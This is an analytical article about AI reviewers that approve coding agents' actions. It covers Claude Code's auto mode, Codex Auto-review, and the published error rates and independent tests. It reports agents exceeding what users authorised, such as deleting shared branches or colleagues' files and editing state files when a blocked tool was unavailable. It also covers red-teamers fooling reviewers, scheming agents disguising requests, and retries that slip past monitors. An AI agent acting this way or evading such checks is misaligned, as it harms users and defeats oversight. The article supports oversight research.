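The testers may have done worse than developers would at their own jobs, because they were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose from a bad command. Knowing they were being evaluated could have had the opposite effect. Clearly dangerous commands also suit this reviewing model, which has more trouble judging whether a user has agreed to something risky. Since every planted command was dangerous, the experiment did not measure false rejects, and a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%.

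Anthropic also sells the product and published the result to justify its new default. In a 2026 blog post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison agreed that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. He also pointed out that the model still missed 11% of the commands, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results. These problems can't easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often developers would catch a dangerous command on a system they are responsible for.

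An independent survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), found the same habit among 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

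Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were not much more careful about its actions. Of those who reviewed most or all of the code carefully, 61% often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. The share was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who did not (43%). This second difference remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

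### What the prompts cost

Each approval prompt stops the agent until someone answers, which makes it hard to leave a long task running. Users respond by turning off some or all of the prompts. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which is nearly the same as allowing any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

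OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of internal users let every command beginning with "python" run without review. One user's settings always allowed a command that launches a second agent with its safeguards off.

One remedy is to ask for permission less often. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that a sandbox, which limits the files an agent can change and blocks its network access by default, cut permission prompts by 84%. It also reports that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but interrupt the agent more often. Some of them apparently now watch for the agent to go off course instead of checking each step, which works only if they notice the problem before the harmful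 command runs.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode doesn't send every action to the reviewing model. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives the order in which Claude Code decides:

1. It applies the user's own rules, which can allow, deny or require a prompt for particular actions. Auto mode suspends the broadest "allow" rules, such as the ones for any Python program.
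2. It allows actions from a fixed list that only read information, along with edits to files inside the project. Developers can usually undo those edits because version control keeps the older copies. Edits to certain sensitive files, such as Claude Code's own settings, still need review.
3. It sends everything else to the reviewing model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. This includes most shell commands and network requests.

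The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty default rules about what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting unknown code, and bypassing review on shared systems. A list of exceptions allows routine steps, such as installing software the project already declares. The classifier then checks whether the user authorised the action, a stricter test than whether it would help with the task.

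In a case from Anthropic's internal records, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by name and tried to delete them. The classifier is instructed to block this, because the user might have meant only the copies on their own computer and the deletion could not be undone. In another case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name, though that job could have belonged to someone else.

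Users can also set limits in conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the classifier should block any attempt to upload code until the user lifts the restriction. But it has to find that message in the transcript each time, so it can lose the restriction when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a formal deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

### What the classifier sees

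The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the tool results.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. It did worse on a set of real dangerous actions when it could read the agent's prose and the tool results, possibly because a longer transcript is harder to read and includes the agent's justification for the action. It let the fewest dangerous actions through when it saw only the tool calls, but it also blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

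Leaving out the tool results removes information the classifier may need. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. It may also be unable to determine what a command will do. The command `make clean && make` normally deletes temporary build files and rebuilds a program, but a project file called the Makefile determines what it deletes, which could include the source code.

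Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Shall We Approve?*. They built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a counterpart with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They compared auto mode with their own system, Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, reports the effects to a reviewing model, then keeps or reverses the changes. Both systems ran inside Claude Code with the same agent.

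| Inside Claude Code | Auto mode's classifier | Caper |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous tasks that ended in harm (%) | 62.7 | 6.9 |
| Safe twins with a false reject (%) | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Tasks with harm on SABER, a broader benchmark (%) | 14.8 | 10.0 |

Both systems used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so these are not error rates for auto mode as Anthropic ships it. The comparison does show that the same reviewing model can do far better when it is shown what a command did. The difference was smaller on SABER, whose tasks were not designed to hide the harm inside a tool.

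Giving Caper's reviewing model the full conversation did not make up for the lack of a report on the command's effects. Without the report, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, and the model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of the safe twins. The method is limited because no software can reverse an email or a payment, so Caper cuts off network access during the trial run.

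### How many dangerous actions get through

Anthropic published error rates for each of the classifier's two passes in March, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 52 real dangerous actions were "overeager", meaning the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Dangerous actions allowed (52 real cases) | Dangerous actions allowed (1,000 synthetic data leaks) |
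|---|---|---|---|
| Fast pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower pass reviews only the actions the fast pass flagged, so it can release harmless actions flagged by mistake but cannot catch a dangerous action the fast pass missed. It released about 95% of the harmless actions the fast pass had flagged and about 11% of the dangerous ones. The benefit of this tradeoff depends on how rare dangerous actions are. The two-pass design also saves computation, because most actions clear the fast pass and never need written reasoning.

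The 17% corresponds to about nine of 52 cases. The Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the uncertainty in a proportion from a small sample, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 9/52, n is 52, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The resulting interval is 9.4% to 29.7%, so the classifier might miss anywhere from about one such action in eleven to nearly one in three. The interval accounts only for chance variation. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

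In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user said "clean up the PR", referring to a proposed set of code changes, and the agent tried to overwrite the history stored on the server. In other cases, the classifier treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the instructions, but every fix it found cost more than it gained. (Independent researchers have since stress-tested auto mode with requests whose target or scope is ambiguous, which a later section covers.)

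A formal rule would not remove this difficulty. A rule monitor can require the user's approval before the agent overwrites anything, but someone or something still has to decide whether "clean up the PR" counts as approval.

### Later evidence from attacks and production

Anthropic later worked with Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, to find weaknesses in the classifier. Apollo shared some of its successful synthetic attacks and withheld others for a second test. Anthropic's main change was to give the classifier more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether the project contains unsaved work. Claude Code checks for unsaved work itself, so the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent for that information.

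The share of attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. This figure combines the attacks that Anthropic had seen with the ones it had not. On the unseen attacks alone, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed but now missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it had originally missed 12% of the unseen attacks as well, its new miss rate on them would be about 7.8%:

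0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02 ≈ 0.078

Most of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks of the same general kind. We can learn little from the rate about ordinary use, where agents rarely act this maliciously.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, and had a model grade how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. ("Serious" meant at least 7 on a scale of 0 to 10, the level of deleting rows from a live database.)

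These percentages don't measure how often harm occurs in each mode, because they leave out unflagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and ten in each involved serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the percentages would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. This could happen if auto mode sessions ran longer and so gave the safety systems more to flag.

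People also chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have had different tasks and habits. A fairer test would assign users to a mode at random and count harmful actions across all their sessions. The same problem affects Anthropic's report that auto mode users propose about 25% more code changes, since the developers who adopted the mode early may have been more productive anyway.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

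OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on its sandbox. Actions that the sandbox permits need no review. For anything else, such as reaching the network or editing a file outside the project, Codex must request approval. In Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, a second agent rather than the user answers these requests.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

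| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Reviewed and denied, then continued by a safer route | 4 |
| Reviewed and denied, then stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Auto-review interrupted someone for only three of the 720 requests, all of which would have required a person under manual approval. This fits OpenAI's broader estimate that sessions stop for a person roughly 200 times less often with Auto-review. Most of the 10,000 actions ran in the sandbox without needing review.

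In a separate sample, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. OpenAI treats this as a measure of usability. The reviewer therefore rarely obstructs users, but its few denials were not necessarily mistakes, because tired users may have approved some dangerous requests.

The reviewer correctly denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. This figure is not directly comparable with auto mode's 83%, which comes from real cases that may be harder. Auto mode caught 94.3% of Anthropic's synthetic examples of data leaks. Neither company has published results for both systems on the same overeager actions.

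The two reviewers also work from different information. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, its reviewer sees the agent's visible messages and the relevant tool results as well as the user's messages and the tool calls. It can also look things up without changing anything, although it rarely does. The extra information should help it determine, for example, where a job name came from, but also exposes it to text that Anthropic chose to remove from its own reviewer's input. Neither reviewer sees the agent's hidden reasoning.

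Red-teamers, who try to make a system fail, have misled both reviewers into approving actions they should have blocked. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". They also warn against relying on it to catch scheming, in which a model strategically hides what it is trying to do. Such a model could make its request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions.

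### When the decision returns to a person

Both systems involve the user after repeated denials, because an agent that keeps proposing blocked actions may be stuck, confused or under an attacker's influence.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| After one denial | The agent tries another approach | The agent must find a materially safer approach, or stop and ask |
| Limit on denials | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews, within one turn |
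| At the limit | The user approves actions by hand again | The software ends the agent's turn |
| If the user disagrees with a denial | The user can approve a retry by hand | The user can approve one retry, which the reviewer checks again and may still deny |

In Claude Code, auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. If no user was present to approve it, as in an automated overnight run, the March version of auto mode ended the run. In the version described in Anthropic's later documentation, the software refuses the action but lets the agent keep working.

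Recent versions of Claude Code also usually give the agent only the words "Blocked by classifier", without a reason. Explanations helped most of the models that Sankar and colleagues tested, so leaving them out may make it harder for some agents to recover. But it also gives the agent less information to use if it tries to get around the block.

Counting denials does not catch false accepts. In the tester study, the reviewing model allowed 116 dangerous commands, and none of them would have counted towards the limit.

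Developers would rather have check-ins depend on what the agent is about to do. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% wanted it to ask before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when their instructions were ambiguous. Formal rules can handle many cases where the agent should ask before a sensitive change. For example, a Claude Code user can require a prompt before every upload of code, and auto mode cannot override that rule. Recognising an ambiguous instruction takes judgement, and the classifier's mistakes about consent show that it often fails at this.

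Asking less often may also not make people good reviewers, since the testers missed many dangerous commands even early in a session. Showing them more than the command might help. In the same survey, developers who inspected the changes to their code were less likely to approve several of the riskiest types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. This is only a correlation, but a prompt could easily list the files that a command would change, much as Caper's report does for its reviewing model.

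Anthropic accepts that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users who want to follow that advice should set a rule that always requires their approval before such changes, because otherwise the review depends on the classifier correctly classifying them as high-stakes.

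## How far an assessor's verdict can be trusted

How far an assessor's verdicts can be trusted depends on both its error rates and how often the model is right before anything is checked. The same assessor's acceptances can therefore be reliable on easy problems and unreliable on hard ones.

Let p be the chance that a try is correct, t the chance that the assessor accepts a correct try, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Of all tries, a share pt are correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f are wrong and accepted. The credibility of an acceptance is therefore

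pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose an assessor accepts 95% of right answers (t) and 5% of wrong ones (f). If the model is right 20% of the time, the credibility of an accepted answer, meaning the chance that it is right, is 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.04), or 83%. If the model is right only 2% of the time, the credibility is 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.049), or 28%. The assessor is equally good in both cases, but in the second there are 49 wrong answers for every right one, so it accepts more wrong answers than right ones.

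### More tries, same credibility

A sound verifier has an f of zero, so retrying can only help. With an imperfect assessor, retrying makes it more likely that something gets accepted, but doesn't make the accepted answer more likely to be right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for independent tries. If s = pt + (1 − p)f is the chance that the assessor accepts any given try, then

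P(accepted answer within N tries, and it is correct) = (pt / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the credibility, which doesn't contain N. The second is the chance that the assessor accepts anything at all. With the same t and f as before:

| | Tries | Accepted and correct | Accepted and wrong | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 20% | 1 | 19% | 4% | 77% |
| | 10 | 77% | 16% | 7% |
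| p = 2% | 1 | 2% | 5% | 93% |
| | 10 | 14% | 36% | 49% |
| | 50 | 27% | 70% | 3% |

On the hard problem, 50 tries turn a system that usually returns nothing into one that usually returns a wrong answer.

Across a mixed set of problems, accepted answers are less likely to be correct when the system gets more tries. If half the problems are hard, about 70% of the answers accepted on the first try are correct. With unlimited tries, the figure drops to about 55%, because the system then returns an answer to every hard problem too.

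Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in real programs. They let models retry Python problems until a program passed the ordinary HumanEval tests, then checked that program against a much larger hidden suite. The models solved the easy problems within a few tries, so later acceptances came from harder problems, where false accepts were more common. They also scored each correct program as 1 and gave each wrong one a penalty. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models, even if computation was free. With that penalty, an acceptance is worth having only if its credibility is above 80%. The easy problem in the table barely reaches that level, and the hard one is far below it.

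Those models are obsolete, but the ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any model whose assessor sometimes accepts wrong answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) use this ceiling to compare assessors in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They define "verifier gain" as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the model's unaided accuracy, which is the most that unlimited retries could add. In their tests with 144 pairs of models, verifier gain predicted the actual improvement better as the number of tries rose from three to ten.

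Rejecting correct answers matters most when the model can't try again. In data that Iyengar analysed, a coding agent's first patch fixed the software problem 32.5% of the time. Filtering these patches through a reviewing model lowered the rate to 25.1%, because the reviewer rejected some correct patches and the agent had nothing to replace them with.

The value of f also depends on both the generator and the assessor, so it can change when a developer upgrades the generator. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval and found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o, probably because stronger models make subtler mistakes. Stroebl and colleagues found that accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. Both findings can be true because stronger models write fewer wrong programs to begin with. Suppose the weak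 model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the tests accept every correct program. With Iyengar's values of f, the credibility of an acceptance is 88% for the weak model and 97% for the strong one.

### When danger is rare

The same arithmetic applies to a monitor that looks for dangerous actions. Anthropic published error rates for auto mode of 17% false accepts and 0.4% false rejects. If 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous, a reviewing model with those error rates catches about 8 and misses about 2. It also blocks about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions, so only about one in six of its blocks stops a dangerous action.

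The incidence of 10 in 10,000 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Dangerous actions per 10,000 (assumed) | Caught | Missed | Harmless actions blocked | Blocks that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |

A user who checks the blocked actions will therefore mostly find false alarms, even though the model blocks only one harmless action in 250. These false alarms may be acceptable if the agent can easily find another way to do what was blocked. They are worse if the user learns to override every block.

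An "allow" verdict looks very credible in comparison, mainly because dangerous actions are rare. In the middle row, 99.98% of allowed actions are harmless, but 99.9% of all the actions were harmless to begin with, so an assessor that allowed everything would do nearly as well on this measure. It would also score 99.9% on Amazon's measure of soundness. For rare dangers, the share of dangerous actions that an assessor catches is much more informative.

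Retries can also help an agent get past a monitor. If an agent proposes three variations of a dangerous action and each has an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. The real figure could be much lower, because a reviewing model will often judge similar proposals the same way, but the risk is still a good reason to stop an agent after a few denials.

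### How choosing the best score selects for errors

In best-of-N selection, a system generates many answers and submits the one with the highest score. The score often comes from a reward model, a model trained to rate outputs. This method is more sensitive to the assessor's errors than accepting or rejecting answers one at a time, because a single wrong answer with an inflated enough score is chosen over all the correct ones.

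Suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct, 68% are wrong and score lower than the correct ones, and 2% are wrong but contain something that makes the assessor score them above everything else. The system succeeds if it has at least one correct answer and none of the misleading ones:

P(success) = 0.98^N − 0.68^N

| Answers generated (N) | 1 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer submitted | 30% | 71% | 80% | 67% | 13% |

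At first, generating more answers helps because it makes a correct one more likely to be among them. Beyond about ten, extra answers mainly increase the chance that the assessor gives a wrong answer the top score. The top score keeps rising, so someone who watched only the scores would think the answers were still improving.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Their theorem shows that, as N grows, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. This does not make the rise and fall inevitable, as they describe it, because quality could also rise steadily, fall steadily, or fall and then recover.

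Which of these happens depends on the very top of the score range. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the expected quality of the winner as

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) × N u^(N−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

Here u is an answer's percentile when the assessor ranks the model's answers by score, and Q(u) is the average true quality at that percentile. Every percentile counts equally when N = 1, but the top 1% of scores gets nearly half the weight when N = 64. An assessor can therefore rank most answers well and do well on an ordinary accuracy test, yet still select bad answers.

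Gui and colleagues also worked out what happens when the score is the true quality plus a random error. If the errors follow a bell curve, choosing from more answers keeps helping. If very large errors are common enough (a heavy-tailed distribution), the winner's expected quality eventually falls back to that of a randomly chosen answer as the number of answers grows. It can fall even lower if the assessor's errors are larger for bad answers than for good ones.

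In practice, such failures appeared in only a few cases when 13 reward models were tested on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was at least as good as average. The six exceptions were all in programming. One reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, did best when choosing between two programs, and its success rate was 5.9 points lower when choosing among 32. Three others did worse than random choice even with two programs, and had lost between 7.6 and 17.1 points by 32. The other combinations might still fail with many more answers, because an error too rare to affect the choice among 32 answers can determine it among 3,000.

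Limiting N on the six bad combinations recovered about nine points, but choosing the right limit requires answers that someone has already marked as right or wrong. Soft selection, which picks at random but favours higher scores, also recovered about nine points. It helped less in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of models that control robots, where it raised safe completions from 44.5% to only 45.8% in one noise condition and cut violations from 9.8% to 8.2%.

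### Shared mistakes

The formulas so far treat f as a fixed rate, but the assessor's mistakes may fall on exactly the outputs that the generator gets wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. The models in both studies are old now, and if the trend has continued, the problem is worse for current ones.

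Lu and colleagues found that models accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family than from other families, and that checking across families gave the largest gains. Model family may not explain all of this, because a strong model's wrong answers may be harder for any assessor to catch, as Iyengar's figures suggest, and its high accuracy leaves less room for improvement.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, separated these effects. They had six models judge their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images, without showing which model had written each answer. They adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. All six were still more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high. A judge that accepted half of comparable errors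 from other models would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

Hiding the first answer and having the model solve the problem again didn't help much, because in 79.0% of cases it repeated the original error or gave a compatible answer. A better method was to find one visible detail that would distinguish the answer from an alternative, then have a fresh copy of the model look for it without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the false accepts but also rejected 12.1% of the correct answers that the judge had accepted.

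Switching to another family of model is an obvious remedy, but it may achieve less than it seems to. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates e₁ and e₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both accept one is

e₁e₂ + r √(e₁(1 − e₁)) √(e₂(1 − e₂))

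If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are uncorrelated, they will both accept the same 1% of false claims. Gorbett and colleagues, using one method of reading models' internal states, measured a correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. These correlations would raise the share of false claims that both models accept to 4.2% and 3.3%, respectively. Halving one model's error rate within the same family would lower the share from 4.2% to 2.9%, so a more accurate assessor can be a better choice than a less similar one.

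Their measurements support this. Pairs of models from different families jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, and pairs from the same family accepted 9.8%. A second method of reading the models' states showed a small difference in the opposite direction. But the models in each pair judged fixed claims that neither had written, so the experiment did not test for the preference for one's own errors that Jin and colleagues found. None of this research measured how large the effect is when Claude reviews Claude's actions in auto mode.

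Tests written by a model can share its mistakes too. In *Verification Trap* (2026), a system chose among 64 programs using model-written tests that rested on the same false premise as the programs. Increasing the number of tests from five to 30 did not change how often the system passed over a correct program on one benchmark, and lowered that rate by only about 2.6 points on another.

### Panels and biases of model judges

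Another common remedy is to have several models vote. Correlated errors limit how much this can help, and a standard formula estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 model judges to check product labels for online shops and measured an average correlation of 0.36 between pairs of judges, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The panel still did better than any single judge. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent ones, but the best single judge matched or beat the panel on all three datasets. A vote can be less accurate than the best judge alone if weaker judges make the same mistake and outvote it.

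Iyengar shows that taking the majority of several verdicts makes acceptances less credible if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. On a set of maths problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges. Using nine verdicts instead of one raised the acceptance rate of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised that of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, so the success rate hardly changed. On difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and using nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate by up to 4.8 points.

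Judges also respond to things that have nothing to do with quality. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) swapped the order in which eight judges saw two answers. More accurate judges changed their verdicts less often, but one of the stronger ones, MiniMax-M2.7, still changed 14.7% of them. A controller can manage this bias fairly easily by running each comparison in both orders and treating a changed verdict as a tie. When there are many candidates, Kwok and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons by first arranging the candidates in a ring and comparing neighbours, so that each is shown once first and once second. They then compare every candidate with only the few that did best in this round.

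Other biases are harder to cancel. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially ones from the same company, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. It understates the accuracy of stronger models for a similar reason. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a decision model, another kind of automated judge. Both graded work lower than human raters did, and the language models repeated nearly all of the decision model's confident errors. Reordering the answers would not reveal these shared errors, and the two kinds of judge would appear to confirm each other.

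Developers can detect some errors that two models share without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give both models a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the check can't distinguish them from two models that are right. It therefore gives a minimum for the shared error rate but no useful maximum.

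### Conformal calibration

With labelled examples, developers can get a maximum. Conformal calibration is a statistical method for turning an assessor's scores into a rule with a known limit on its error rate. To keep false accepts at or below 5%:

1. Collect 99 outputs that people have confirmed are wrong.
2. Have the assessor score each of them, with higher scores meaning that it considers the output more likely to be right.
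3. Accept a new output only if it scores above the fifth-highest of the 99.

If a new wrong output comes from the same source as the 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The rule accepts it only if it lands in the top five, so the chance of a false accept is at most 5%. In general, with n wrong outputs and a threshold at the m-th highest score, the limit is m / (n + 1). With 52 dangerous actions, the size of Anthropic's set, the lowest possible limit is 1/53, or about 1.9%.

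The method works with any score, but a bad assessor ends up with a high threshold and rejects most correct outputs. The limit holds on average over possible sets of examples, so an unlucky set of 99 can still produce a threshold that is too low.

A more familiar version returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with, say, 95% probability. Statisticians call that probability "coverage". It doesn't measure how much of what matters the assessor examines, so an assessor could have 95% coverage and never check whether an action is reversible. Research on repeated tries, such as *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), instead uses "coverage" for the chance that at least one try is correct.

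Limiting the false accept rate also doesn't limit the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The assessor at the start of this section had a false accept rate of exactly 5%, and on hard problems 72% of the answers it accepted were wrong. The limit also applies only to the average across all types of cases, so an assessor with a 5% rate could accept 1% of common mistakes and 40% of a rare kind.

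The guarantee fails if new cases stop resembling the examples. This is clearest when an attacker designs actions to score well, but upgrading the generator can also cause it. Iyengar compared two sizes of Llama 3.1 on maths problems, and for 16 of 19 reward models, a fixed threshold accepted more wrong answers from the larger Llama. The difference disappeared after he reset the threshold for each generator.

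Retrying also breaks the guarantee, because the 5% applies to a single wrong output. If a model produces ten wrong outputs and each has an independent 5% chance of acceptance, the chance that the assessor accepts at least one is 40%. Best-of-N selection has a similar effect because it selects outputs with unusually high scores. Developers can avoid this problem by running the whole selection process on labelled tasks and calibrating on the wrong answers it selects. The limit then holds for the system's final answers, provided that a rejection ends the attempt instead of starting another.

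## What an assessor does not check

The error rates in the previous section all describe outputs that an assessor examines. An assessor with excellent error rates can still let harm through for any of four reasons:

- The software never sends it the action, as when a coding agent edits a file instead of running a command.
- Nobody has specified the property that matters, such as whose files the agent may delete.
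- It cannot see a fact that it needs, such as who owns the job with a given number.
- Each action is harmless by itself, and the harm comes from a long series of actions or from several agents.

### Actions that skip the assessor

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode, in which a reviewing model approves Claude Code's actions. The test used 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, or clean up old files and branches. Each request made the user's aim clear but left open exactly which targets it covered, how much the action could affect, or how risky it was. An answer key listed what the agent was allowed to change.

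The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 36.8% were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without sending them to the reviewing model. Working back from the published percentages gives these approximate counts:

| | Out of scope | Within scope | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| File edits that skipped review | 51 | 42 | 93 |
| Reviewed and allowed | 64 | 47 | 111 |
| Reviewed and blocked | 27 | 22 | 49 |
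| Total | 142 | 111 | 253 |

Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the out-of-scope actions (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). The reviewing model examined 160 actions and allowed 70.3% of the out-of-scope ones among them. Even a perfect reviewing model would have missed the 51 unreviewed edits, which made up 36% of all out-of-scope actions.

The gap was widest for file cleanup, where auto mode missed 92.9%. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, the agents achieved the same effect by editing the files that recorded the system's state.

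### Why Anthropic's figure was 17%

Anthropic had reported that auto mode missed 17% of dangerous actions. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the workload and don't think the two results conflict. A miss rate is an average over whichever dangerous actions are in the test. A reviewing model that misses 10% of clear violations and 75% of ambiguous ones would miss 16.5% of the violations in a test set where one in ten is ambiguous, and 68.5% in a set where nine in ten are.

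Anthropic's 52 cases were also limited to actions that a person had recognised as a problem, while the answer key in the independent test counted violations that a person might not have noticed. Neither figure is a good estimate of an ordinary developer's risk, which depends on how often their requests leave the scope unspecified.

The reviewing model blocked 31.9% of the permitted actions it examined and 29.7% of the out-of-scope ones, so it hardly distinguished between the two on these requests.

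### Whether auto mode now reviews file edits

Anthropic exempts project edits because developers can review them through version control and reviewing each one would slow down routine coding. This is reasonable for source code that nobody has run yet. But version control can't undo what another program has already done after reading the edited file, such as cancelling a job.

The exemption, which does not cover certain sensitive files, was still in place in late November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. The reviewing model checks some edits later, when the agent commits or pushes them. For example, it should block a change that would make an automated build send a password to a new destination. This later check can stop harm that begins only after the commit, but not harm from a file that a running program reads immediately.

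Code Mode, where the agent writes code that makes several tool calls, has a similar gap. The reviewing model examines the code once before it runs, but not the individual calls inside it.

### Rules that nobody stated

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The reviewing models allowed 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. These figures exclude actions that skipped review, so the comparable figure from the earlier test is 70.3%.

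These results don't show that auto mode has improved since then, because Claude Code's agent proposed only 24 out-of-scope actions and the number of misses varied across three passes over them (13, 10 and 16).

In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewing model approved. The answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the request had not mentioned ownership. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke only rules that did not appear in the request or in any earlier tool output.

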